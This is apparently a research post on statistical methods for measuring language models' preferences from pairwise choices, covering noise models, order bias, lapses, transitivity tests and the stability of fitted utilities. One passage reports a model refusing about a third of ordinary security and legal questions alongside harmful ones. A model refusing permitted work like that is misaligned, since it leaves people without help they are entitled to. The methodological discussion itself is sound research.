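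The models' internal scores are more informative. Buchanan and Foster divided the pairs into thirds by difficulty and measured the bonus in each third. In Llama 3.1 70B, the bonus averaged 0.56 and varied by only about 0.07 between thirds, contrary to the indifference account. In Gemma 2 9B, it averaged 0.79 and varied by 0.90.

When both letters stood for the same portfolio, Qwen 3 14B gave almost all of its probability to one letter. Its scores for the two letters must have differed by at least 7.7 on average, whereas the average bonus was 1.4 when the portfolios were different (own calculation, for temperature 1). That looks much more like a placeholder for indifference, although a model may treat two identical descriptions differently from two different options that it values equally. The indifference account could therefore be right for some models and wrong for others. Settling the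 dispute for GPT-4o would require the same measurement on pairs where its preference is clear.

Another test is to let the model declare a tie. If it answers A only because it can't say "neither", it should stop favoring A when ties are allowed. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tried this with models that judged pairs of texts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT almost never declared a tie, and their order-bias scores barely changed (from 0.17 to 0.15 for GPT-4 and from 0.38 to 0.43 for ChatGPT). Cohere's model declared a tie in a third of cases and its score fell from 0.33 to 0.08, as the indifference account predicts. Three other models declared ties in at least 88% of cases, which left too few choices to measure the bias. These are old models, and judging texts may differ from choosing between outcomes.

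### Random answers and refusals

Some answers have nothing to do with either option, for instance because the model has misread the format. If a share α of answers is random in this way, α is called the lapse rate, and

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α)Φ(d/s)

Near indifference, a lapse rate of α multiplies the slope of the choice curve by 1 − α, which multiplies the apparent noise by 1/(1 − α) (own derivation). A lapse rate of 10% raises the apparent noise by 11%, and a rate of 50% doubles it. Close pairs alone aren't enough to tell whether lapses or a larger sigma flattened the curve.

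Widely separated pairs can reveal lapses. With a lapse rate of α, the better option can't win more than 1 − α/2 of the trials, however much better it is. At a lapse rate of 10%, even very easy pairs stop at 95%, while ordinary noise would let them approach 100%. Lapses also make the noise appear to grow with distance. At the same lapse rate, the fit overstates the noise by 11% near indifference, by 36% where the true normal score is 2, and by 84% where it is 3. With order effects, the overstatement shrinks with distance. For an order bonus equal to s, it falls from 65% near indifference to 42% at a score of 2 and 32% at a score of 3 (own calculations).

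Researchers should therefore include some pairs with obvious answers, such as $10,000 against $1,000, even though a procedure that selects close pairs tends to skip them. If the model never chooses the worse option in 300 such trials, the lapse rate is probably below 2% (own calculation).

Refusals can act like a high lapse rate for certain topics. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, GPT-OSS-120B refused harmful requests, but it also refused in about 34% of cases involving security and legal topics and 26% of those involving attempts to manipulate the model. The post also reports another sign of distorted utilities. A linear probe predicted the utilities of safety topics better when trained without those topics, as if including them added more noise than information.

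The distortion depends on how the researcher scores a refusal. If a refusal counts as half a win for each option, a refusal rate of 35%, the rate for harmful requests, raises the apparent noise near indifference by 54% and keeps every choice proportion below 82.5%. A refusal rate of 26% raises the noise by 35% and keeps the proportions below 87% (own calculations). Counting a refusal as a loss for the harmful task would instead lower that task's utility. Leaving refusals out avoids the ceiling, but the remaining answers may come mostly from the mildest requests.

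Refusals are also systematic. A model choosing between a harmful task and a harmless one can avoid the harmful task by picking the other, but when both are harmful, it can avoid them only by refusing. The lapse rate would then be highest for pairs of harmful tasks, and Case III could give those tasks large individual sigmas, as though the model found them ambiguous. It is safer to record refusals as a third outcome and report how often each pair produces them.

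### Error rates in six language models

In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) tried to separate positional errors from general ones without knowing the right answers. Six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compared texts at a temperature of 0.1. Li used 100 texts of each of five types, ranging from academic abstracts and short poems to paragraphs of invented words.

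The simpler of Li's two methods assumes that every answer has the same probability ε of being wrong. Li gave each text a score equal to its wins minus its losses, counting a pair as zero when the answers in the two orders disagreed. If the answers follow one ranking of 100 texts perfectly, the scores are 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Li simulated error rates between 0 and 0.5 and chose the rate at which the simulated scores departed from this sequence as much as the real scores did. The second method uses one error rate for pairs in which the better text comes first and another for pairs in which it comes second.

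When ChatGPT compared short poems, the uniform error rate was 13%, and the positional rates were 15.5% with the better poem first and 10% with it second. Error rates were mostly below 20% for meaningful texts and between 20% and 50% for invented or random words. Li concluded that the two positional rates are generally similar and close to the uniform rate.

A uniform error rate is equivalent to a lapse rate twice as high, because a random answer is wrong half the time. An error rate of 13% therefore corresponds to a lapse rate of 26%. Li's method has no sigma, so it assumes that a model is as likely to err when comparing a brilliant poem with a terrible one as when comparing two poems of nearly equal quality. The estimated error rates must therefore include some of the ordinary noise in close pairs.

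The conclusion about position is doubtful. If errors are independent with rate ε, the two orders will disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs, never more than half. For paragraphs of random English words, Qwen's answers in the two orders disagreed on every pair, so position decided all of them. That requires an error rate near 0 in one order and near 1 in the other. Li searched only for rates between 0 and 0.5, and obtained 40.5% and 40%. In ten of the 30 combinations of model and text type, the two orders disagreed on more than 65% of pairs, which no two rates in that range can produce (own calculation). The two positional rates may look similar largely because the search was limited to that range.

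The error rates also depended on the prompt. Li left out the type of text, translated the request into Chinese, or removed the system prompt, and each change moved the estimates by 35% to 39% on average. Qwen's error rate more than doubled in Chinese, while Claude's fell by 9% without the system prompt. Some models occasionally declined to choose when the system prompt was removed, and Li replaced those replies with a random 1 or 2, which adds a few lapses that the models did not make.

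### Differences between wordings

Suppose every wording of the question shifts each option's utility by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation ω. If a researcher pools the answers from many wordings, these shifts add to the noise that was already there:

P(i over j) = Φ(d / √(2(σ² + ω²)))

The apparent sigma is √(σ² + ω²), which is 1.41 times the true sigma when ω equals σ (own derivation). Unlike order effects and lapses, this inflation can't be detected from the pooled counts, because the curve is still a cumulative normal.

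A researcher can easily split the total by counting the answers to each wording separately. Suppose a model is asked to choose between the kayak and the storage account in ten wordings, 100 times each, and the kayak wins 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 times. These results have a variance of 0.163 when converted to normal scores. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.019, which leaves 0.144 for real differences between wordings. Normal scores measure utility differences in units of s, so 0.144 is ω²/σ². Wording therefore accounts for 0.144/1.144, or about 13%, of the apparent σ², and the other 87% is variation between answers to the same wording (own calculation). One pair gives only a rough estimate, so a researcher would average over many pairs. The estimate also applies only to the kind of wordings tried, since stranger wordings would give a larger ω.

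Wording can also change sigma itself. Buchanan and Foster presented the same kind of portfolio choice in a baseline format, as a compact table and in plain sentences. Llama 3.1 8B was clearly averse to risk in the baseline format and almost indifferent to it in the table, so the format changed its utilities. Qwen 3 8B was about as averse to risk in the plain sentences as in the baseline, but an extra percentage point of return affected its scores 40% less. If that point has the same utility for the model in both formats, its sigma rose by about two thirds (own calculation).

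The order effect can depend on the wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* compared fifty prompts and found that imperative ones seemed to favour the first option more, while parentheses may push the model towards the second. Preferences were stronger under prompts with decisive or judgmental vocabulary than under those about aesthetics or psychology. Researchers should therefore present the options in both orders for every wording, since an order effect could otherwise look like a difference between wordings.

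### Separating the effects

A single formula can include all of these effects. If option i comes first and the wording shifts the utility difference by δ, then

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α)Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ + b + δ)/s)

and b changes sign when option i comes second (own derivation). What remains in s is the random draw of the answer, which temperature controls, along with anything the researcher didn't record and any misfit from choices that follow no single ranking, such as cycles. The table lists what each effect does to a fit of pooled answers and how to measure it separately.

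| Effect | Apparent noise near indifference | Signature in the data | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus b for first place | Multiplied by exp(b²/2s²) | The winner changes when the options swap places, mostly in close pairs | Ask every pair in both orders and estimate b |
| Bonus b for a label | Multiplied by exp(b²/2s²) | The answer follows the letter when the letter moves | Vary labels and places independently |
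| "Always A" as a mark of indifference | Correct, because 50% is the right proportion | The bonus vanishes in clear-cut pairs | Compare answer probabilities in both orders for close and distant pairs |
| Random answers at rate α | Multiplied by 1/(1 − α) | Choice proportions never exceed 1 − α/2 | Include pairs with obvious answers |
| Refusals | Depends on how they are scored | Missing choices cluster around certain options | Record refusals as a separate outcome |
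| Wording shifts with standard deviation ω | σ² becomes σ² + ω² | Proportions differ between wordings by more than sampling error | Repeat each of several wordings many times |

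## Does a single ranking plus noise fit the choices?

Order effects, lapses and differences in wording can inflate sigma even when a language model has one consistent ranking of the options. A model might also have no single ranking. Researchers can check for this, because some patterns of choice are impossible under Case V whatever the utilities are.

### What Case V rules out

Suppose a language model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates, so if the model chooses A over B in 80% of trials and B over C in 70%, it must choose A over C in at least 80%.

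Case V implies strong transitivity. The distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C, so it is at least as large as either, and Case V divides all three by the same σ√2. The argument works for any curve, normal or not, on which the choice probability never falls as the utility difference grows. Strong transitivity therefore also holds for Bradley–Terry, for a constant lapse rate, and for a constant order bonus averaged over both orders, so none of these can explain a violation.

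Case III, which gives each option its own sigma, doesn't imply the strong form. Let A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and sigmas of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Then

P(A over B) = Φ(0.5/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = 0.9998

P(B over C) = Φ(0.5/√(0.1² + 2²)) = 0.60

P(A over C) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 2²)) = 0.69

A is further from C than from B, but it beats C much less often than it beats B because C's value varies so much. A wrong assumption about noise can reverse a ranking. If a researcher asked about each pair equally often and fitted Case V, the best fit would place C above B and predict that C wins 56% of the trials between the two, although B actually wins 60% (own calculation).

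Case III still implies an intermediate condition called moderate stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. This follows because the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences A minus B and B minus C, and the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations. The normal score for A over C is therefore at least the sum of the two utility gaps divided by the sum of the two standard deviations, and that ratio lies between the normal scores of the other two pairs. The argument also works when the options' random shifts are correlated. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) shows that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of a broad class of models that divide the utility difference by a measure of how different the options are.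 *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that such a denominator allows features other than utility to affect how random a choice is.

In a majority cycle, a language model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time. This contradicts all of Thurstone's cases, because with normal noise the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time. A cycle would therefore require A's mean to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

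Other kinds of noise can produce cycles. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) illustrates this with dice that carry different numbers. For a simpler example, suppose A's momentary value is always 3. B's is 5 in 40% of trials and 2 in the rest, and C's is 4 in 60% of trials and 1 in the rest. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64%, and C beats A 60% (own example). Each option has an average value, but the choices form a cycle because the noise is lopsided and differs between options.

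### Seven language models and four tasks

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, tested strong transitivity on seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to decide which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders under four wordings of the system prompt.

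To measure violations, they ranked the options by average win rate and examined every set of three. In each set, they took the proportion of trials in which the top option beat the bottom one and subtracted it from the more lopsided of the other two proportions. The shortfall was this difference, or zero if the difference was negative. For example, if A beats B in 80% of trials, B beats C in 70% and A beats C in 75%, the shortfall is 0.05. The violation measure is the average shortfall over all sets. It can miss violations, because win rates don't always put the options in order of utility. In the Case III example above, C has a higher average win rate than B, so this method would rank the options A, C, B and find no shortfall (own calculations).

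Sampling error creates some shortfalls even in a perfectly transitive chooser, so the researchers built a null model to estimate how many to expect. They fitted a curve relating the gap between two items' average win rates to how often the better item wins, requiring only that the curve never fall, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task.

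Pooling several wordings could cause violations by itself, because each wording might produce a different ranking. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The violations exceeded the simulated average every time, and every result was significant at the 5% level, but the size of the excess varied widely. OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall when choosing whom to sacrifice was typically 9 percentage points larger than the null model predicted, while Qwen 3.6 35B's on city sizes was only 0.02 points larger. An excess as small as Qwen's would hardly affect an estimate of sigma.

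Fixing the order can produce a cycle, because one item in each pair then always gets the bonus for coming first. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the item with the lower number always comes first, and coming first adds 1 to an item's utility. If the standard deviation of the difference is also 1, the model picks item 1 over item 2 in 66% of trials, item 2 over item 3 in 66%, and item 3 over item 1 in 58% (own calculation). These choices form a cycle even though the model follows Case V apart from a constant order bonus. Averaging over both orders would remove the cycle, so the safest test would do that while keeping the wording fixed.

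However, a constant order bonus can't explain all the results. The researchers listed the cities from largest to smallest, so for a model that knows the sizes, such a bonus could cause violations in only one of the two orders, but the excess appeared in both.

The null model is also an approximation, because equal utility gaps don't always produce equal gaps in average win rate. If sigma is 1 and utilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the average win rates of options with utilities 0 and 1 differ by 0.16, while those of options with utilities 3 and 4 differ by only 0.06. The better option wins 76% of the time in both pairs (own calculation). Even a perfect Case V chooser would therefore not fit the null model exactly. Running the test on simulated Case V choosers would show how often it wrongly rejects them.

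### Several rankings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though each ranking is consistent on its own. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785.

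Their mixture model has two steps. It picks ranking k with probability πₖ, then makes a Bradley–Terry choice using that ranking's utilities and its lapse rate αₖ:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ)))]

Here μᵢₖ is option i's utility in ranking k. Including the lapse rate stops random answers from looking like disagreement between rankings.

The researchers allowed up to five rankings and calculated the effective number of rankings from their weights. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. People's judgments about whom to sacrifice split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The table gives the estimates for the language models. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning the estimation algorithm had not settled on a reliable answer.

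| Language model | Whom to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

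A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. When choosing whom to sacrifice, it consistently protected children and pregnant women ahead of executives and criminals. The estimates near 5 are less informative because five was the maximum, and because in tests on simulated data the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

The rankings needn't represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Because the question has a right answer, the researchers call this "structured confusion".

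The mixture model predicted held-out pairs at least as well as ordinary Bradley–Terry in most cases, with the largest gains on choices about half-lives and about whom to sacrifice. This is good evidence against a single scale with equal noise. But the mixture model was compared only with Bradley–Terry, with and without lapses, so the results don't show that a mixture of rankings would predict better than a single ranking with unequal sigmas.

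The number of rankings also doesn't track the violations. In choices about whom to sacrifice, the mixture model fit Gemma 4 31B with one ranking and GPT-OSS 20B with nearly four, yet Gemma's excess shortfall was larger, at 3.3 percentage points against 2.6. If several rankings were the main cause of the violations, we'd expect GPT-OSS to have the larger shortfall. Either something else is breaking strong transitivity in Gemma, or the mixture model is missing some of Gemma's rankings.

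### Other explanations

Unequal sigmas are an obvious possible explanation. The paper states that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, but this is true only if every option's noise is independent and has the same distribution. Rejecting the null model is therefore evidence against Case V but not necessarily against Case III, which Mazeika and colleagues use. Denver, for example, could have a very large sigma. Sets of three that included Denver violated strong transitivity in 13.8% of cases, compared with an average of 5.7%, as we should expect if Denver is unusually noisy.

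Correlated noise can have the same effect even if all the sigmas are equal. Suppose A is a kayak with a free paddle, B is the same kayak without one, and C is a cloud storage account. Anything that makes the model value kayaks more at one moment raises the utilities of A and B together. With mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, sigmas of 1 and a correlation of 0.98 between A and B, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C 76% of the time (own calculation). Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from multiple rankings.

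Cycles are stronger evidence because they also contradict Case III and correlated normal noise. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The paper shows only this cycle and gives no overall rate. A rate would need to allow for sampling error, because flipping a coin once for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three (own calculation).

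A cycle can also come from comparing options on more than one dimension. Suppose a model protects the younger of two people if their ages differ by more than 15 years, and otherwise protects the one with more children. Ann is 20 and has no children, Beth is 32 and has one, and Cara is 44 and has two. The model protects Beth over Ann, Cara over Beth, and Ann over Cara (own example). It follows its rule every time, so neither noise nor switching between rankings causes the cycle.

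Researchers can sometimes tell this apart from a mixture of rankings by adding the three proportions in the cycle. At most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true in any one ranking, so the proportions from a mixture of rankings total at most 2. Under the age rule, they total 3. The same limit of 2 applies to every random utility model in which an option's value doesn't depend on what it is compared with (own derivation).

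| Pattern in the true choice proportions | Rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C less often than in the more lopsided of the other two pairs | Case V | Case III, correlated noise, several rankings |
| A beats C less often than in either of the other two pairs | Every model with normal noise around one set of utilities | Lopsided noise, several rankings, comparison on several dimensions |
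| A majority cycle whose proportions total 2 or less | The same models | The same explanations |
| A cycle whose proportions total more than 2 | Every random utility model and every mixture of rankings | Comparison on several dimensions |

### Why larger models seem to have few cycles

Mazeika and colleagues reported a cycle rate of under 1% for the largest language models. This is consistent with the widespread violations of strong transitivity in the later study, because a model can violate strong transitivity without producing any cycles, as in the Case III example.

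The item sets also differ. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so most sets of three outcomes probably contain at least one very easy choice, which makes a cycle unlikely. Fifty jokes or fifty pedestrians are likely to be much closer to one another in utility.

Model size may also explain some of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models with up to 405 billion parameters and found many more cycles in the less capable ones. Chawla and colleagues tested much smaller models, but several were newer, and size is a poor guide to ability when comparing models from different generations.

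It is also unclear what the 1% measures. Mazeika and colleagues refer to an appendix for the method, but the appendix doesn't describe it. They might have looked for cycles among majority choices or among single sampled answers, which can give very different results. A model that chooses A over B in 69% of trials, B over C in 69% and A over C in 84% has no majority cycle, but if it answers once for each pair, the three answers form a cycle about 16% of the time (own calculation). Applying both measures to both sets of choices would show whether the models differ.

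### A direct test of the fit

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) proposes a test of whether a single scale can reproduce all the choice proportions. In a generalised Thurstone model, each option i has a utility μᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is F(μᵢ − μⱼ), where F is a known curve, such as the cumulative normal curve in Case V.

For the test, the researcher splits the answers for each pair into two halves, fits the utilities to one half, and uses the other half to measure how far the true choice probabilities are from the fitted ones. Squaring the gaps between observed and fitted proportions without correcting for sampling error would exaggerate the misfit. If a pair's true probability is 0.7 and the fit is exactly right, the squared gap with ten answers will still average 0.021 (own calculation).

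Makur and Singh avoid this by using a different quantity for each pair. If i wins Z of its k trials against j in the second half, and the fitted probability is F, the pair contributes

Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F² − 2F·Z/k

The average of Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) is p², where p is the true probability, and the average of Z/k is p, so the whole expression averages (p − F)², with no contribution from sampling error in the second half. The researcher sums the expression over the pairs, computes the same total for datasets simulated from the model, and rejects the model if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated totals.

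With n options, k answers per pair, and data on every pair, the smallest misfit the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). For 50 options and 20 answers per pair in each order, this is a typical gap of just under 3 percentage points between true and fitted probabilities (own calculation from the paper's approximate formula).

They applied the test to a public leaderboard where people choose between responses from language models, so the models are the options and not the choosers. Case V and Bradley–Terry both fitted well for small groups of models, and Case V was still adequate for the nine models with the most data. With 21 models, about 60% of random splits of the data gave a total above the threshold. Adding options also makes the test more sensitive, so this may not mean that the fit got worse.

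The test could be used on a language model's own choices, with some care. It treats the two orders of a pair separately, so an order effect can cause a rejection even if the model has one consistent ranking. Averaging over both orders first would avoid this. The theory also assumes that no choice probability is very close to 0 or 1, which many large language models would violate. Finally, it assumes that all options have the same noise distribution, so a rejection counts against Case V but not Case III.

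Rejecting Case V could also mean that the normal curve has the wrong shape. *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference* (Cavagnaro and Regenwetter, 2023) avoids this ambiguity by using models that assume only that a more strongly preferred option is more likely to be chosen. If these models fit and Case V doesn't, the researcher could keep the single scale and change the curve.

### Held-out accuracy

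Studies of language models usually report a simpler check, which is how accurately the fitted utilities predict the preferred option in held-out pairs. Mazeika and colleagues convert each choice distribution to a single preferred option before calculating accuracy, so an 11 to 9 split counts the same as a 20 to 0 split.

Accuracy at predicting majority choices tests the ranking but hardly tests the noise. If a language model follows one ranking in 70% of its answers and the exact reverse in the other 30%, it will choose the higher-ranked option 70% of the time in every pair, however far apart the options are. With enough answers per pair, the utilities would predict every majority choice. But Case V would be badly wrong, because it requires distant pairs to be more lopsided than close ones. A check for strong transitivity would not reveal the problem, since three choice rates of 70% satisfy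 it, but a test like Makur and Singh's would, because no set of utilities gives 70% for every pair.

Testing the noise assumption requires comparing predicted probabilities with observed proportions. For example, across all the held-out pairs where the fit predicts 80%, the favourite should win about 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Qwen 3.6 35B's choices of whom to sacrifice, and found that the mixture model's predictions were closer to the observed proportions than those of a single ranking with lapses.

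### What sigma means after a rejection

Makur and Singh prove that, under their assumptions, exactly one set of utilities comes closest to the true choice probabilities in terms of likelihood, even when a Thurstonian model cannot reproduce those probabilities. As the number of answers grows, the estimates approach this set and their standard errors shrink, so small standard errors are not evidence that the model is right.

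Sigma then combines random variation with everything that a single scale can't represent. It also depends on which pairs the researcher asked about. One example is the language model that follows one ranking 70% of the time and its reverse 30% of the time. If the researcher asks only about neighbouring options, each step has a normal score of 0.52, so the first option is placed 5.2 above the eleventh and the model should almost always choose it over the eleventh. If the researcher asks about the first and eleventh options directly, the difference is only 0.52 (own calculation). The ratio of noise to the distance between these two options therefore differs by a factor of ten, although the model's behaviour is the same. Procedures that favour close pairs would make this model look much less noisy than it is.

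Replacing Case V with Case III may solve the problem if the choices violate only strong transitivity. Each option's sigma would then be meaningful again, provided the new model passes its own tests. If the choices contain real cycles, no set of sigmas for normal noise will make the model fit. A mixture could give each ranking its own utilities and noise, but a single sigma would not describe any of the rankings.

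A rejection also undermines predictions for pairs the researcher never asked about. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that researchers can estimate a full set of choice probabilities from noisy comparisons if they assume strong transitivity, but not if they assume only moderate or weak transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues' default procedure asks about only 7% of the pairs among 500 outcomes (own calculation). Any average over all pairs, including decisiveness, would then depend mostly on the fitted model's predictions for the other 93%.

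## Does a small sigma show that a preference is stable?

A single scale with a small sigma may fit all of a language model's choices under one prompt but fail to predict its choices under another. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a cloud storage account in 99 of 100 trials. The researcher then adds a line to the system prompt saying that the model works for a file-storage company, and the model picks the storage account in 99 of 100 trials. Sigma is equally small relative to the gap between the two options in both settings.

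Whether that preference is stable depends on which of four questions we are asking:

- Does the model give the same answer when someone repeats the question?
- Does a second measurement in the same setting produce the same scale?
- Does the scale survive a change of setting?
- Does the scale predict what the model does in other tasks?

Sigma is relevant only to the question about repetition. The table shows combinations of sigma and agreement between two settings, using invented counts of how often the kayak wins.

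| | The settings agree | The settings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma is small relative to the gap | 99 of 100 under both prompts | 99 of 100 under one prompt, 1 of 100 under the other |
| Sigma is large relative to the gap | 52 of 100 under both prompts | 60 of 100 under one prompt, 40 of 100 under the other |

A model that is indifferent between two options should choose each about half the time, so varied answers alone don't show that its preference is unstable. If a model picks the kayak 52 times out of 100 under both prompts, and the split stays near even across many other wordings, the model is stably indifferent.

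An even split doesn't show that a model is noisy, either, because two options with the same utility split evenly whatever sigma is. A researcher can test for noise by adding something of value to one option. Suppose the researcher adds $100, which has a utility of 1 for the model, to the kayak. If sigma is 0.2, the kayak's share rises from 50% to more than 99.9%. If sigma is 5, it rises only to 56% (own calculation). Both models were indifferent before the $100 was added, and neither was unstable.

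### What a correlation can't detect

Researchers usually compare two settings by correlating the two sets of fitted utilities. They usually use Pearson's correlation, which is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. If every utility in the second setting equals the corresponding utility in the first multiplied by a positive constant *a*, the covariance and the second standard deviation both contain the factor *a*, which cancels, so the correlation is exactly 1.

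In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the utilities fitted under the plain and cluttered prompts therefore correlate perfectly, although the clutter doubled the ratio of noise to utility differences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives this insensitivity to scale as a reason for using Pearson's correlation. The insensitivity is useful when the aim is to recover a ranking, but it makes the correlation useless for detecting a change in sigma.

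Conversely, sigma can stay the same when the ranking changes. Suppose that under another prompt the model chooses C over B in 69% of trials, B over A in 69%, and C over A in 84%. Sigma, the spread of the utilities and decisiveness are all the same as under the plain prompt, but the ranking is reversed and the correlation is −1. Any other reassignment of the same utilities among the options would also leave these three measures unchanged.

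A high correlation can also hide many reversed preferences. If both sets of utilities follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, the share of pairs that the two sets rank in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. That is 4.5% of pairs at r = 0.99, 11% at 0.94 and 20% at 0.8 (own calculation). Most of the reversed pairs will be options with similar utilities, but a correlation doesn't show whether a model still prefers one particular option to another.

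### Remeasuring in the same setting

The best replication evidence is the correlation of 0.94 between Gemma-3-27B's original utilities and those from repeated measurements. Suppose each fitted utility is a true value plus an independent error. If the true values have standard deviation τ and the errors have standard deviation e, two runs will correlate at τ²/(τ² + e²). A correlation of 0.94 then implies that e is about a quarter of τ (own calculation). Measurement error alone would make two runs disagree about the order of roughly one pair of tasks in nine.

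It is tempting to infer from a high replication correlation that the model's choices are consistent. But errors in the utilities also shrink as the researcher collects more answers. If each option faces n comparisons with well-measured opponents of similar utility, the variance of the error is about πσ²/n, and the replication correlation is about

1 / (1 + πσ²/(nτ²))

A fairly consistent model, with a sigma of half the utility spread, would replicate at about 0.95 with 15 comparisons per option, while a model four times as noisy would replicate at about 0.99 with 1,000 (own derivation). The noisier model would appear more stable because the researcher asked it more questions.

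*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) shows that some language models repeat a whole ranking much more consistently than others. It uses Q-sorts, in which a participant arranges statements along a scale by how strongly it agrees with them. Each model did the sort ten times in each condition. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1's sorts had a stability score of only 0.47, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two Qwen3 models scored 1.000, even at temperature 0.7.

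GPT-5.1 could have a reproducible ranking despite its low score. If 0.47 is the average correlation between two of its sorts, an average over ten sorts should correlate at about 0.90 with the average of ten more (own calculation). A perfect score doesn't show that a ranking is meaningful, because a model that always left the statements in the order it received them would score 1.000 if that order never changed. The paper treats stability as a property of the elicitation procedure, separate from validity, which it assesses by whether a model's sorts have the same structure as people's.

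Sampling settings can also guarantee consistent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* elicited choices at temperature 0, where repeated answers agree even when the preference is weak. The fitted noise then comes from order effects and from choices that are inconsistent with a single ranking, so a small sigma is not evidence that the model's preferences are strong.

### Superficial changes

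Mazeika and colleagues checked how well utilities correlate across changes that shouldn't matter, including translation, typing errors, new labels and long technical logs placed before the question. They compared these correlations with a baseline of randomly generated utilities. The correlations for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were well above this baseline, but it is easy to exceed because random utilities correlate at about zero with anything.

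A more useful baseline would be the correlation between two runs in the same setting. Suppose two runs in the same language correlate at 0.95, whether English or Arabic, and an English run correlates with an Arabic run at 0.93. Dividing 0.93 by 0.95 gives 0.98, an estimate of the correlation between the true utilities in the two languages, without estimation error. If the English and Arabic runs had correlated at only 0.7, the corrected figure would be 0.74, and the language would clearly matter.

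In one check, Mazeika and colleagues tracked the utilities themselves, rather than their correlations, for seven options at ten points in a software-engineering log. They found little drift. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted trends had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If those are changes per step, the steepest would add up to about 0.6 by the end of the log. That is small on a scale from roughly −3 to 3, but if sigma were 1, it would change a 50–50 split between two options to 67–33 (own calculation). A long context could therefore change which of two similar options the model usually picks while leaving the overall ranking nearly intact.

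Changing the answer format had a larger effect in an informal study posted online, which gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choices among twelve tasks. The models either replied freely or had to name an option in a fixed computer-readable format. The tasks were rated with a Bradley–Terry model, with "Do nothing" set to zero. Both models, in both formats, agreed on which tasks were better than doing nothing, but the sizes of the ratings differed considerably, in some cases by more than the error bars allowed.

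Agreement on the signs is weak evidence of stability here. The tasks included the five that Anthropic had found an earlier Claude model liked most and the five it liked least. The disliked ones included engineering a lethal virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants, and any change of format would be unlikely to make these attractive.

The differences in size are harder to interpret, because extra noise in one format would shrink all its ratings by the same factor. A researcher could check for this by dividing each task's rating in one format by its rating in the other. A constant ratio would suggest noise, while a ratio that varied across tasks by more than the error bars would suggest that the preferences changed or that refusals affected the ratings. Refusals may matter because both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely.

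### System prompts that state a preference

By contrast, Gemma's default utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with its utilities under new system prompts, each of which stated a like or dislike for one of eight topics, such as cheese. Estimation error can't account for the drop. If the new utilities were as reliable as the default ones, correcting for error would raise the correlation only to 0.12 (own calculation). About 46% of pairs would change order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

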